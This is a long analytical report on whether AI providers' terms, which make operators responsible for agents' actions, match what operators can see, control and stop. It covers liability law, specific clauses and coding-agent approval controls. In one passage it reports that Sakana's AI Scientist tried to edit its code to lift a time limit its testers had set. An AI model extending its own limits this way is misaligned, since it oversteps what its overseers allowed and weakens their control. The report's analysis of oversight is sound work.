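# Whether disclaimers that make operators responsible for AI agents match what operators can oversee

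## Who is an AI agent's operator, and what can they be responsible for?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a person's goal by acting through software tools, with little or no step-by-step instruction. The companies that supply agents usually include disclaimers in their terms, which move responsibility for what an agent does from the supplier to the customer who runs it. Whether these disclaimers are fair, or even workable, depends on how much of the agent's conduct the customer can see, understand and stop. It also depends on what "responsible" means, since people use the word in at least four senses and often switch between them without noticing.

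### From a goal to an action

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, uses the example of booking a holiday to explain AI agents. A person tells the agent to plan and book the holiday. The agent splits the goal into steps (choose a place, find a room, book travel, keep to a budget) and then carries them out. It buys the flights through a web browser, downloads the boarding passes and prepares an itinerary. If the hotel has its own agent, the two agents can settle the room and the price with hardly any human involvement.

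In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe an AI agent as a language model, which interprets the goal and plans how to reach it, and an "action layer", which carries out the plan through tools, memory and outside services. The model may misread the goal or fill in a missing detail with a false assumption, and a tool may fail halfway through. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the person asked for and what the agent did the goal-plan-execution gap. One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran past the time limit its testers had set, the system should have shortened them, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

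People have long given tasks to machines, but a person who gives an AI agent a goal also lets it decide which steps to take.

### The people around one agent

Suppose the owner of a small homeware shop subscribes to an agent and tells it to keep the shelves stocked as cheaply as possible. When the shop's usual lamp supplier raises its prices, the agent finds a cheaper maker abroad and prepares an order. The shop's assistant gets an approval prompt, a request that a human allow the action, on their phone and taps "yes" between customers. A month later, one of the lamps overheats in a customer's flat and burns a guest.

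The provider is the company that supplies the agent or the model inside it. The owner is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets an agent to work and accepts its terms. The assistant is the supervisor, the individual whose job is to watch or approve the agent's work. The guest is an affected third party, who agreed to nothing and may never have heard of the shop. If the owner worked alone, she would be both operator and supervisor, as is normal for many small businesses and private users. The provider's side often involves more parties. The Law Commission lists separate jobs for collecting training data, training a model, adapting it to a task, building software around it, testing it and monitoring it in use. A different company may do each job, sometimes in a different country.

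"Operator" has other meanings in this field, which causes confusion. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the EU AI Act's definitions, uses it as an umbrella term that also covers providers, importers and distributors. The Act calls someone like the shop owner a "deployer", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses "operators" for those who develop on Anthropic's platform and "users" for the people who interact with what they build. In this report, the operator is whoever runs the agent under the provider's terms, whether a multinational or a person booking a holiday.

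### Four things "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility in 1968. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) revised the list for AI in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Four questions matter for the shop, and each can have a different answer.

Responsibility here can mean blame, a duty to check, liability to pay or accountability. The owner is to blame if she behaved badly and has no good excuse. She may also have had a duty to vet a new supplier before the order went out, and such a duty exists whether or not anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this forward-looking kind "active responsibility". Liability concerns who must compensate the guest. For accountability, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that an actor is accountable when it has to explain and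 justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. They apply the definition to public agencies, but a product-safety regulator asking the shop how the lamp reached the shelf is a forum in the same sense.

An operator can be blamed for harm only if they had some power to prevent it. A duty to check also requires that power, unless it is a formality, because telling operators to verify what nobody can see achieves nothing. Answering to a regulator instead requires records and an explanation. An operator might be unable to stop a bad order but able to account for it afterwards, or the reverse.

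Who has to pay depends on which legal rule applies. The details below concern English law and come largely from a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes views on how that law applies to new technology. Very few cases about AI liability have reached the courts, so much of what follows is informed prediction.

The main rule between people who have no contract is negligence, which is liability for fault. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026), a summary by a lawyer who sat on the Taskforce's expert group, explains that the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. A careless user of AI is likely to be liable on this basis, but the developer of a general-purpose model mostly is not where the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. So even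 without a disclaimer, negligence is already more likely to make the operator liable than the developer.

The Law Commission doubts that an operator could escape liability by arguing that nobody foresaw what the agent did. It imagines a household robot that passed every test and then, for reasons nobody can establish, injures an infant. The law can treat even a very small risk as foreseeable, and the exact mechanism need not be; as the Commission puts it, "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". Defendants have a better chance if they can show that they took all reasonable precautions. Their power to prevent harm therefore matters here too, because it determines which precautions were open to them. The Commission notes that a healthcare provider using an AI diagnostic system has immediate control in one respect, since it can stop using the system, but may have had little control over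 the design. The shop owner is in the same position. She could have declined to use the agent at all, and a defender of operator responsibility can argue that this choice matters a good deal, but it gives her much less precise control than being able to catch one bad order among several hundred.

Strict liability requires no fault. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product can be liable for an injury however careful the producer was. The Law Commission adds that where suing the producer is not practical, the victim may have a claim against the importer or, in some cases, the supplier. The burned guest might therefore recover from the shop without proving that anyone there was careless, but the claim would be for a defect in the lamp. An agent is pure software, which Whittaker reports is unlikely to count as "goods" under the Act. The Law Commission intends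 to review this point.

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong, as an employer pays for an employee's, again without personal fault. If the assistant was careless in approving the order, the shop may have to pay even though the owner trained him properly and was away that day. Nobody can be vicariously liable for the agent, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong. So if the owner switches off the approval prompts and lets the agent order unattended, there is no employee whose carelessness the law could attribute to the shop, and the guest loses one route to compensation. The guest could still claim that the owner was herself negligent to switch off the prompts. Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, expects a liability gap to emerge in this way as systems replace employees, and considers a statute that would create a form of vicarious liability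 for AI. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in its own summary of the Taskforce's statement that the risk of harm without fault "typically lies where it falls" unless a contract provides otherwise, which here means that the guest bears the loss.

Contract is the other way to make a blameless person pay, and disclaimers use it. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's view that parties are free to divide risk between themselves and that AI poses no special difficulty here. A promise to cover a loss can bind a business even if the business was not at fault and could not have prevented the loss. But a contract binds only its parties, so the owner's agreement with the provider does not by itself take away any claim the guest has against either of them.

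The Law Commission says one purpose of product liability is to place responsibility on those in the supply chain who are best able to reduce harm and to insure against it. This differs from the test for blame, so a disclaimer can pass one test and fail the other. It may be unjust to blame the shop owner for a burn she could not have prevented, but making her business pay may still be defensible if it carries the insurance and keeps the profit from cheap lamps. If the provider can reduce the risk more cheaply than ten thousand shop owners can, however, the same reasoning puts the cost on the provider.

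### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody may deserve the blame is Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose among real alternatives. Matthias argued that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The manual specifies what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can handle it predictably, and she accepts responsibility for the results by putting it to work. His simplest case is a candle, for which the manual is common knowledge. A man who uses a candle properly and burns his house down is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because people don't expect candles to do that.

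Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that judges new terrain by its record of the ground it has already crossed, and that drives into a hole as a result. The operator did not command this, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on experience the rover gathered after landing. Supervision cannot always solve the problem, because the machine may have better information than the person watching it, or may process too many variables too quickly for that person to follow, like the controller of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. Neither the operator nor the maker can predict what the machine will do. The machine cannot bear responsibility in their place and, as the Law Commission observes, cannot legally be sued or prosecuted. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic,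 or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

His machines are unpredictable because they go on learning after delivery. An agent built on a language model can be unpredictable without learning on the job, because it makes a plan for each goal and revises it when it meets an error. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue more generally that responsibility gaps can arise without learning, from opacity or from the number of people and organisations involved. Unlike the man with the candle, the shop owner has no dependable account of what the agent will do. Her contract with the provider gives her the responsibility that used to come with the manual, though she may have much less control.

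But the argument proves less than it seems to. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that he described a gap only in culpability. His own text supports them. He wrote that when a remotely driven rover is lost in a sandstorm through nobody's fault, society blames no one but still shares the cost, for instance through taxation and insurance.

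Other philosophers deny that a gap in blame is much of a problem. Bridges sometimes collapse with nobody culpable, and Simpson and Müller (2016), as summarized by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, argue that society accepts this so long as engineers took all reasonable precautions. They say society can accept the same of AI if the risk, both overall and to each person, is as low as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find this close to question-begging, because engineers have settled standards of reasonable care for bridges, and whether anyone can set such standards for AI is the question in dispute. Their objection seems right, and the lack of a standard is especially awkward for operators, since a court hearing a negligence claim would have to measure them against one.

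### Four conditions of oversight

If blame depends on control, we need to know what controlling an agent involves. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, name four conditions for effective oversight. The shop owner could apply a test based on each one.

- Knowledge of the system: can she say in advance what the agent is able to do and where it is likely to fail?
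- Observation of its actions: can she see what the agent did, and on what assumptions, in a form she can make sense of?
- Control over its behaviour: can she set limits that hold, such as a list of approved suppliers?
- Intervention in time: can she stop or reverse a mistake before it does harm?

Intervention depends on the other three. The assistant had a button that would have stopped the order, but if the prompt had shown only a price and a quantity, he would not have known that the maker was new and would have had no reason to refuse. Passi and Singh warn that people in his position can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures that others shaped.

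Different people can also meet different conditions. In the shop, the owner chose the settings, the assistant saw the prompt, and the provider knew most about how the agent tends to fail. Together they might meet all four conditions without preventing the lamps from going on sale.

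## What do terms of service make operators responsible for?

When the shop owner opened her account, she accepted her provider's terms, probably without reading them. The terms determine what she and the provider can claim from each other if the agent goes wrong. Most providers draw on the same half-dozen clauses, but a customer who is "responsible" for an agent may have quite different obligations under different clauses.

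### What each clause does

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a convenient example because they deal with agents directly. They define "Actions" as things the service does on the customer's behalf, "such as software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions", and most of the later clauses apply to Actions as well as to text. The terms cover two of Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, when people use them on an individual plan.

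Anthropic supplies its services and Actions "AS IS", without any warranty that they are accurate, reliable, secure or fit for a purpose. A customer who sues for breach of contract must show that the provider broke a promise, and an "as is" clause is meant to ensure that the provider has made none. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, have a similar clause.

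Other clauses assign the agent's conduct to the customer. Anthropic makes customers responsible for "all Actions", including any they never asked for or approved. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a supplement updated in November, have a section on autonomous agents, which the company calls "dots", and related features. Customers are "responsible for actions they [the dots] take and content they share", and for any purchases. Neither company limits this responsibility to cases where the customer was careless. "Responsible" seems closest here to "liable to pay", though neither company specifies a meaning.

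A duty to review concerns how the customer should behave. Anthropic's customers agree that they should not rely on outputs or Actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". That wording suits text better than purchases, because someone can check text before using it, but an order already exists by the time an agent reports placing it. OpenAI has adapted its wording more to agents. People who use its agents must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and "reviewing actions and communications". OpenAI requires customers to evaluate ordinary text output before they use or share it, but does not specify whether they must review an agent's actions beforehand. If the shop's assistant looked through the week's orders every Friday, he might satisfy the agent clause without ever having a chance to stop the order for lamps.

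Vercel, which hosts websites and sells AI tools for building them, comes closest to having a clause written for unattended modes. Under its *Terms of Service*, the customer's settings determine how far the AI may act alone, and the customer must choose suitable "permissions, confirmation processes and other safeguards". Customers "agree to be legally bound" by what the AI does in accordance with those settings. If the shop owner's provider used this clause, switching off the approval prompts would amount to agreeing in advance to every order the settings allowed. Anthropic has a more general clause, under which customers use Actions "SOLELY AT YOUR OWN RISK", whether or not anyone is watching.

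An indemnity makes the customer cover the provider's losses, and a liability cap limits what the provider pays the customer. Anthropic's indemnity covers losses and lawyers' fees related to the customer's use of its services or Actions, and it binds private individuals. OpenAI's consumer terms require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations, and only against claims by third parties. Anthropic's liability cap is $100 or the fees the customer paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. OpenAI's is $100 or twelve months' fees for the service concerned.

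A business customer that skips the oversight OpenAI requires has broken the terms, and OpenAI's indemnity clause covers third-party claims arising from "any violation of these Terms". A missed review can therefore weaken the customer's complaint about the agent and add to what the customer owes.

### When an agent's work counts as the customer's own

In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) examined how nine providers of AI coding tools divide responsibility in their terms: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, GitHub, Amazon Web Services, JetBrains, Cursor, Replit and Sourcegraph. Treude started with a published analysis of 90 coding assistants, checked it against industry summaries, and kept only the tools with publicly accessible terms. This left fourteen documents, in the versions available on 12 February 2026.

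Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses into four categories: ownership of inputs and outputs, responsibility and liability, use of customers' data, and language that anticipates automated or delegated use. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed. Sentences from one provider could fall into different categories. For example, they put OpenAI's statement that users own the output under ownership and the accompanying duty to evaluate it under responsibility.

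Treude reports that all nine providers divide responsibility in much the same way. The providers give customers whatever rights they hold in the output and make customers responsible for whether it is correct and lawful, and for what happens when someone uses it. The evidence for Amazon is thin because the only Amazon document in the collection is a 2023 service level agreement, a type of document that normally deals with uptime, and Treude quotes nothing from it.

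Indemnities varied much more. Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software, asks customers to cover any loss it incurs from their use of the platform. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asks them to cover claims about their inputs and outputs, and Cursor's list includes unauthorised use and violations of law. Treude presents Anthropic mainly as an example of a company that relies on a liability cap, although Anthropic's consumer terms also contain a wide indemnity. The providers also differed over data. OpenAI may use customers' content to improve its services and Replit may train models on content in public apps, while JetBrains separates what customers own from anonymised usage statistics. Some providers were also more open than others about the chance of error.

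Treude adds that developers may see these obligations only once, when they create an account. The documents are mostly long legal texts written for a whole platform, and the duties to verify output or cover losses rarely appear in the product. A supervisor who has never heard of the duty to verify output won't check it on that account, though the duty can still be used against the operator later.

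Most importantly for agents, Treude concludes that the documents treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, "effectively collapsing 'delegation' into 'use'". A programmer who accepts one suggested line of code is therefore in the same contractual position as one who tells an agent to rewrite and release a program overnight. Treude considers this coherent where a person closely supervises an assistant, but leaves open whether it remains adequate when an agent starts and carries out changes itself. Treude proposes instead attaching responsibility to particular events, such as starting a task, approving a plan, carrying out a change and releasing it. In the shop, that would separate the owner's decision to use the agent from the assistant's decision to approve the lamps.

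Such a scheme needs a reliable record of who did what, so Treude calls for tools that log prompts, tool calls and model versions. The scheme would also be harder to write into a contract than a single sentence that makes the customer responsible for everything. Providers have a reason to prefer that sentence, because it spares them from arguing over who is responsible for each event.

OpenAI's section on agents is newer than Treude's collection. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates it to 30 September 2026. In it, OpenAI recognises delegation as distinct, saying that the customer grants "access, authority, and instructions" and that oversight has to match the stakes. But the section only adds to the customer's duties. A customer who sets sensible limits and reviews everything is as responsible for what the agent does as one who never checks.

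### Agents that other companies supply

Companies that neither built nor sold an agent also write terms about it, because agents increasingly log in to their services. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment while their owners watch. It originally had five short rules, according to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Under these rules, agents were responsible for what they posted, and owners were expected to monitor and manage their agents' behaviour.

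Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it had agreed to buy Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (Bloomberg Government, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). Within days, Moltbook had new terms that grant agents no "legal eligibility" and, in bold capitals, make each user "solely responsible for your AI agents and any actions or omissions". AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, a summary of a report in The Verge, quotes a further phrase that extends this responsibility to agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise".

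Nobody can sue an agent, so the old rule made no one responsible for compensation. Owners had a duty to monitor their agents. The new terms make owners responsible for the outcome, so an owner who watched closely and still missed a defamatory post would have complied with the old rules but would be responsible under the new ones.

Vercel's terms also cover outside agents. A customer who gives one a password, a key or access to a code repository agrees to be "legally bound" by what it does on the customer's behalf, and must pay for any Vercel services it uses. Customers also accept that these tools are "electronic agents" under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law on electronic contracts, presumably so that customers cannot disown a deal by arguing that software made it.

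Under Vercel's clause, the customer agrees to be bound by actions that Vercel's own AI takes "in accordance with your settings", and by an outside agent's actions without that limit. If Vercel's AI ignored the customer's settings, the customer could perhaps argue that the action did not bind them. They would still be denied compensation, because Vercel disclaims responsibility for any loss from actions that either kind of tool takes on the customer's behalf.

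MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet from the company Consensys, has similar terms. ConductAtlas' *User Responsibility for AI Agent Actions* (2026) reproduces text that makes a customer who gives an agent credentials "fully responsible for all actions taken by such AI Agent", including blockchain transactions. The customer must also monitor the permissions they grant and promptly revoke them where necessary. Revoking a permission prevents future transactions but does little about completed blockchain transactions, which are generally irreversible.

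These companies have a better argument for disclaiming responsibility for an outside agent than a provider has for disclaiming its own. A host that receives a request with a valid key may be unable to tell whether the customer, an agent or a simple script sent it. The customer at least chose the agent and decided what it could access. Vercel cannot make the same argument about its own AI, because it chose how that AI works.

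### Duties and losses that providers accept

A provider could use its terms to accept some responsibility. A project called Loyal Agents looked for examples in the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as they stood on 19 April 2026, and distinguished four possible positions. A provider may expressly deny that it is the customer's agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts for another person and owes them loyalty. It may not mention agency but still put the risks on the customer, which Loyal Agents calls "implicit risk allocation". It may do neither. Or it may voluntarily accept defined duties, such as following instructions carefully, disclosing conflicts of interest or confirming important steps.

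All four products fell under implicit risk allocation, and paying for a better plan made no material difference. None of the providers accepted the kind of duties Loyal Agents proposes. OpenAI and xAI are more explicit in their business terms, where both state that the company and its customer are independent contractors and that neither is the other's agent. Loyal Agents did its review before OpenAI added its section on dots, but nothing in that section would change the classification.

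Loyal Agents points out that these terms need not settle responsibility for every product. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can promise its customers more than the model's supplier promised it. This is a possibility rather than a finding, and the company would take on a risk that it could not pass back to the supplier.

OpenAI does cover business customers against one kind of claim, that output infringes a third party's intellectual property, provided that the customer did not, among other things, disable or ignore OpenAI's safety features. Because this protection concerns the content of the output, it would not help the shop owner with a burned guest or a badly chosen supplier.

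MetaMask goes further and covers some losses from an agent's actions. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, a technical guide to its wallet for AI agents, the company guarantees transactions "deemed safe" against loss up to $10,000 a month. According to MetaMask's *Agent Wallet*, the software first simulates a supported transaction to predict its effect on the customer's balance, then scans it for threats. It blocks malicious transactions and asks a human to approve doubtful ones. Eligible transactions that pass can qualify for cover, subject to the conditions of a subscription called Transaction Shield.

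At least one provider, MetaMask, will pay for certain losses from agents' actions, even though its general terms make customers fully responsible for agents that use their credentials. The guarantee depends on MetaMask's own screening, which checks for malicious transactions and has no obvious way to detect foolish ones. If an agent paid an honest seller far too much for something its owner did not want, the transaction might appear safe. Still, MetaMask covers some losses in the part of the process that it can check, and the four consumer products do not.

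### A $50,000 mistake

Suppose someone has subscribed to an AI service for a year at $30 a month, about the price Loyal Agents gives for SuperGrok, xAI's paid plan. The subscriber asks an agent to pay a builder's invoice, but the agent misreads the account details and sends $50,000 to a stranger, who disappears with the money.

If the subscriber's contract contained Anthropic's cap, Anthropic would owe at most the previous six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. The fees come to $180, which would cover 0.36% of the loss and leave the subscriber short by $49,820. OpenAI counts twelve months of fees, which raises the cap to $360. Loyal Agents reports that Google's general terms set the cap at twelve months' fees or $200, whichever is greater.

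| Cap | Free user | $30 plan, one month paid | $30 plan, one year paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: six months' fees or $100 | $100 | $100 | $180 |
| OpenAI: twelve months' fees or $100 | $100 | $100 | $360 |
| Google: twelve months' fees or $200 | $200 | $200 | $360 |

For Anthropic's formula to cover the whole loss, the plan would have to cost about $8,333 a month.

Subscribers would probably recover less than even these figures, because a cap is only a maximum. A subscriber would first have to show that the provider broke the contract, which is difficult when the provider supplied the agent "as is" and warned that Actions might not "operate as you intended". In a separate paragraph before the cap, Anthropic also excludes liability for all damages, including direct ones. Read literally, the contract entitles the subscriber to nothing, and the $180 matters only if that exclusion is unenforceable.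 OpenAI's narrower exclusion covers indirect losses such as lost profits or lost data, so a payment to the wrong person might count as a direct loss and be recoverable up to the cap.

All of this assumes the clauses are enforceable, which depends on where the customer lives and what kind of harm occurred. The customer may also have claims outside the contract. OpenAI tells customers to raise errors promptly with their bank or payment provider, and doing so will probably help more than a claim against OpenAI.

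If the agent harms someone else, the subscriber could lose more than the original $50,000. If the injured person sued Anthropic, won $50,000 and cost the company another $20,000 in legal fees, Anthropic could ask the subscriber for the full $70,000 under the indemnity. The terms cap what Anthropic and its associates may owe, but not what the subscriber may owe. OpenAI's consumer terms would require this indemnity from the homeware shop but not from a private individual.

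### Why providers write the terms this way

Providers give reasons for these terms, though usually brief ones. Anthropic describes large language models as technologies "still improving in accuracy, reliability and safety", and says it would not offer its services on these terms without the limits on its liability. OpenAI attributes inaccurate output to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning". Both correctly tell customers that they cannot promise an error-free product.

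Another reason to hold customers responsible, found in OpenAI's section on agents, is that they decide how to use the agent and how much authority to give it. A provider selling the same $30 plan to millions of people cannot know whether a particular agent is sorting holiday photographs or paying a builder. The customer who connects an agent to a bank account does know, and can keep the balance low or require approval for large payments. It seems reasonable for that customer to bear at least some of the extra risk of giving the agent this access.

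Vercel explains the new clauses in more detail in *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026), which accompanied them in June. It says customers are responsible for costly mistakes by Vercel's own AI because they set its permitted scope through their settings and permissions, and because AI can make mistakes, so they have to evaluate its output. Vercel says they are also responsible when outside tools run up a large bill, because it cannot establish afterwards which actions the customer knew about. This last argument is strong, because any customer with an unwelcome bill could claim ignorance if that were a defence.

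The rest of the explanation is weaker. Vercel calls the arrangement "shared responsibility", but the four key responsibilities it lists all belong to the customer. It offers settings to control the AI and activity logs to review what happened. When it asks who decides whether an action was within scope, it answers that customers are responsible for reviewing their settings, but does not say who would decide a dispute.

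The argument from choice also applies to only part of the risk. Customers largely determine how much damage a mistake can do, because they decide which accounts and permissions to give the agent. How often the agent makes mistakes depends heavily on the provider, which selects or trains the model and designs the product around it. A careful customer can reduce the damage from a misread invoice but cannot make the agent read invoices more accurately.

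Anthropic's claim that it could not offer the service without these limits is plausible but hard to assess without knowing how often large losses occur, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a loss rate in its terms. A subscriber on the $30 plan pays $360 a year. If one subscriber in 1,000 lost $50,000 each year, full coverage would cost $50 per subscriber, before administration and fraud. At one in 100, it would cost $500, more than the plan brings in. Even that rate would not justify a cap as low as $180, since a provider can limit its exposure without reducing it almost to nothing. For example, MetaMask's $10,000 monthly limit would cover up to a fifth of a $50,000 loss if the transaction qualified.

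## Do agent products let operators do the checking the terms require?

Many providers' terms require customers to check an agent's work. Customers can do this only if the product shows them the work before it takes effect. The best evidence comes from coding agents, because programmers already checked each other's work through a formal procedure that leaves records.

Many teams keep their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. To change the code, someone opens a pull request, a proposal that shows every altered line. A colleague reviews it and can record an approval. Someone then merges the change into the shared code, and the team later deploys it, which puts it into use. A coding agent can write the change and open the pull request itself. The reviewer is then in much the same position as the shop's assistant with his approval prompt, but has far more to review.

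### Comparing the terms with the products

Treude proposed attaching responsibility to particular events. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, tested how far existing documents allow this. They archived 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, in August 2026 and revised their analysis in September. The set includes documents on four coding agents (GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cognition's Devin), documents on GitHub's controls over what enters the shared code, and eighteen policy documents from seven providers.

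They split the work into nine events: assigning a task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running automated checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. They then looked for five "dimensions" of accountability:

- Authority: who may make the event happen?
- Execution: who did it, and under whose name?
- Verification: who has to check, and does anything force them to?
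- Consequence: whom do the terms hold responsible for the output?
- Record: what evidence remains afterwards?

The product documentation covers most of these questions for most events. The terms cover only the fourth, with a single answer for everything the agent produces. The eighteen policy documents have no words for five of the nine events. Words for the other four appear 70 times, but always with another meaning, such as the "assignment" of a contract. A customer can therefore read both the documentation and the terms and still not know at which event to do the required checking.

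Farrag did the first round of classification alone. A second coder then repeated 25 of the decisions without seeing his answers, and agreed on 23. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81 for whether a product forces a check and 0.75 for who performs it. These figures are imprecise because they rest on 13 and 12 decisions, and their 95% confidence intervals reach down to 0.44 and 0.28. Both disagreements concerned one GitHub rule. The second coder could not find the quoted wording in the archive because the page had failed to download. Much of the remaining material had only one reader.

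### Cursor's approving agent

Cursor is a popular AI programming tool. It became Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), but the documents discussed here use the old name.

Cursor's *Terms of Service* make customers "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with" the use of its suggestions. The company added the warning about risk in June 2025, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025). A separate clause covers a feature that runs code "without manual review or confirmation". Customers who turn it on accept all the risks and must have safeguards, testing and monitoring in place.

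Cursor also sells a product that does some of the evaluating. Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes an agent that examines each pull request, rates its risk and can approve it if the rating is within a limit the customer has set. The agent can take account of findings from Cursor's other reviewing agents and withholds approval if they report something that needs a human. It waits up to about eight minutes for them to finish, but if one of them never started, it decides without that reviewer's findings. Customers can write their own approval rules; otherwise the agent applies Cursor's defaults.

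Cursor states that this "does not replace a full code review". But in its ready-made template, *Assess PR risk and assign reviewers*, Cursor instructs the agent to determine whether a change needs code review at all, and it describes the low-risk changes as "cleared to merge". For those changes, the agent's approval may be the only review. Farrag and Saber read the 32 Cursor documents in their archive and found no general requirement that a human approve an agent's changes before they enter the shared code.

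The terms make the customer responsible for evaluating suggestions, but Cursor's agent does the evaluating and GitHub records an approval. Farrag and Saber do not call this a contradiction. They write that, on an ordinary reading of the contract, the customer remains responsible after delegating the work to anyone or anything, including Cursor's own software. Similarly, a landlord who hires an inspector still has duties to the tenants.

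This seems right as a reading of the contract, but the arrangement is still odd. The customer delegates the check to the company whose agent may have written the code, and that company disclaims responsibility for both the code and the check. Cursor defines "Suggestions" to include "code, outputs, or other functions", so the approval is arguably itself a suggestion that the customer must evaluate. A customer who properly evaluated every approval would save little work by using the product.

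Cursor's customers choose the risk limit and can sensibly reserve automatic approval for spelling corrections. But on Team plans every member can edit the approving agent's settings, so the person who raises the limit may not be the one responsible for the result. By default, the agent's status check also shows success whenever the agent finishes, even if it declined to approve, and a hurried colleague could easily mistake that for approval.

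### GitHub's autonomous agent and its "output"

GitHub describes Copilot cloud agent as "an autonomous agent that has access to your code" and, on another page, lists it among features that can "take action on your behalf". But GitHub's *Terms of Service* (2026) describe only output, meaning "responses and suggestions, including code or other material". They make customers responsible for "reviewing, testing, and validating any Output before use".

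Farrag and Saber searched the AI section of these terms for words such as "agent", "autonomous" and "on your behalf" and found none. The closest provision they found covers machine accounts, which people set up for automated tasks. Under it, the human owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions".

The terms' wording is out of date, but the product supports the duty to review fairly well because it gives somebody a chance to look at the output before use. Copilot cloud agent can only propose a draft pull request, which it cannot approve or merge. The person who asked for the work cannot approve it either, so a team that requires approvals needs a second reviewer.

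GitHub has since made that second person optional. On 1 September, it announced that Copilot's reviewing tool can submit approvals that count towards the number a team requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended the tool's automatic reviews to pull requests written by Copilot cloud agent. Together, these changes appear to let one Copilot product approve another's work. Farrag and Saber also found an "agent merge" option in GitHub's app that lets a user tell Copilot to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the rules allow. Two smaller companies, cubic and Greptile, also sell AI approval of low-risk changes, so Cursor's product is no longer unusual.

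Farrag and Saber found no express duty to verify output in the three documents they searched for GitHub's business customers, although GitHub's terms for personal accounts include one. Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms contain equal numbers of the checking-related words that Farrag and Saber counted, and Sourcegraph states the duty in an AI supplement for businesses that is shorter than GitHub's. The omission therefore may not be explained by businesses needing fewer reminders. The difference in duties between GitHub's business and personal customers may be smaller than it looks, because the general law can impose duties that a contract omits. Farrag and Saber also did not retrieve Microsoft's terms, and GitHub notes that a Microsoft agreement replaces its general terms for customers who buy through Microsoft.

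### Who performs a check, and can the work go ahead without it?

Oversight frameworks often use a single scale, from a human approving every step to no human involvement. Farrag and Saber started with such a scale but could not place Cursor's approving agent on it, because the product does wait for approval, but from an agent rather than a person. They replaced the scale with two questions, asking whether the product refuses to proceed until the check happens and whether a person performs the check.

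| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Product refuses to proceed without the check | Devin's prompt before it deploys to a hosted site | Cursor's approving agent, where the team requires approvals |
| Product can proceed anyway | Claude Code's advice to review changes before merging | Bugbot, a Cursor tool that comments on possible bugs |

Farrag and Saber list eighteen mechanisms, fifteen of which make the work wait for a check. By their classification, a person performs twelve of these checks and software performs three. Four of the fifteen mechanisms apply only in certain operating modes, so a stricter count would be eleven.

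A provider could fairly point to these fifteen controls, but customers have to turn on, can turn off or may have permission to bypass thirteen of them. Vendors state the default setting for only six of the fifteen. Farrag and Saber inferred that the other nine are off until someone selects them, because the documentation explains how to enable them. A software company with a security team can work through these settings. The shop owner might not know they exist, and her terms would not specify which ones to use.

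A person may check very little even when a product requires their approval. By default, GitHub runs a team's automated workflows on Copilot's changes only after someone with the right permissions clicks a button. GitHub tells that person to inspect the changes first, but the button works even if they don't. An administrator can also remove the step, although GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then be able to alter the repository or access its secrets.

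In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and by default blocks the agent from merging any pull request that no human has approved. The user can override the block by retrying the action and approving it manually. Auto mode is the starting mode on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans but is off by default in "headless" runs, which have no interactive screen. Anthropic also warns that limits a user has set in conversation can disappear when the software condenses a long session. An operator might then believe that a rule still holds after the agent has lost it.

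### What an approval proves

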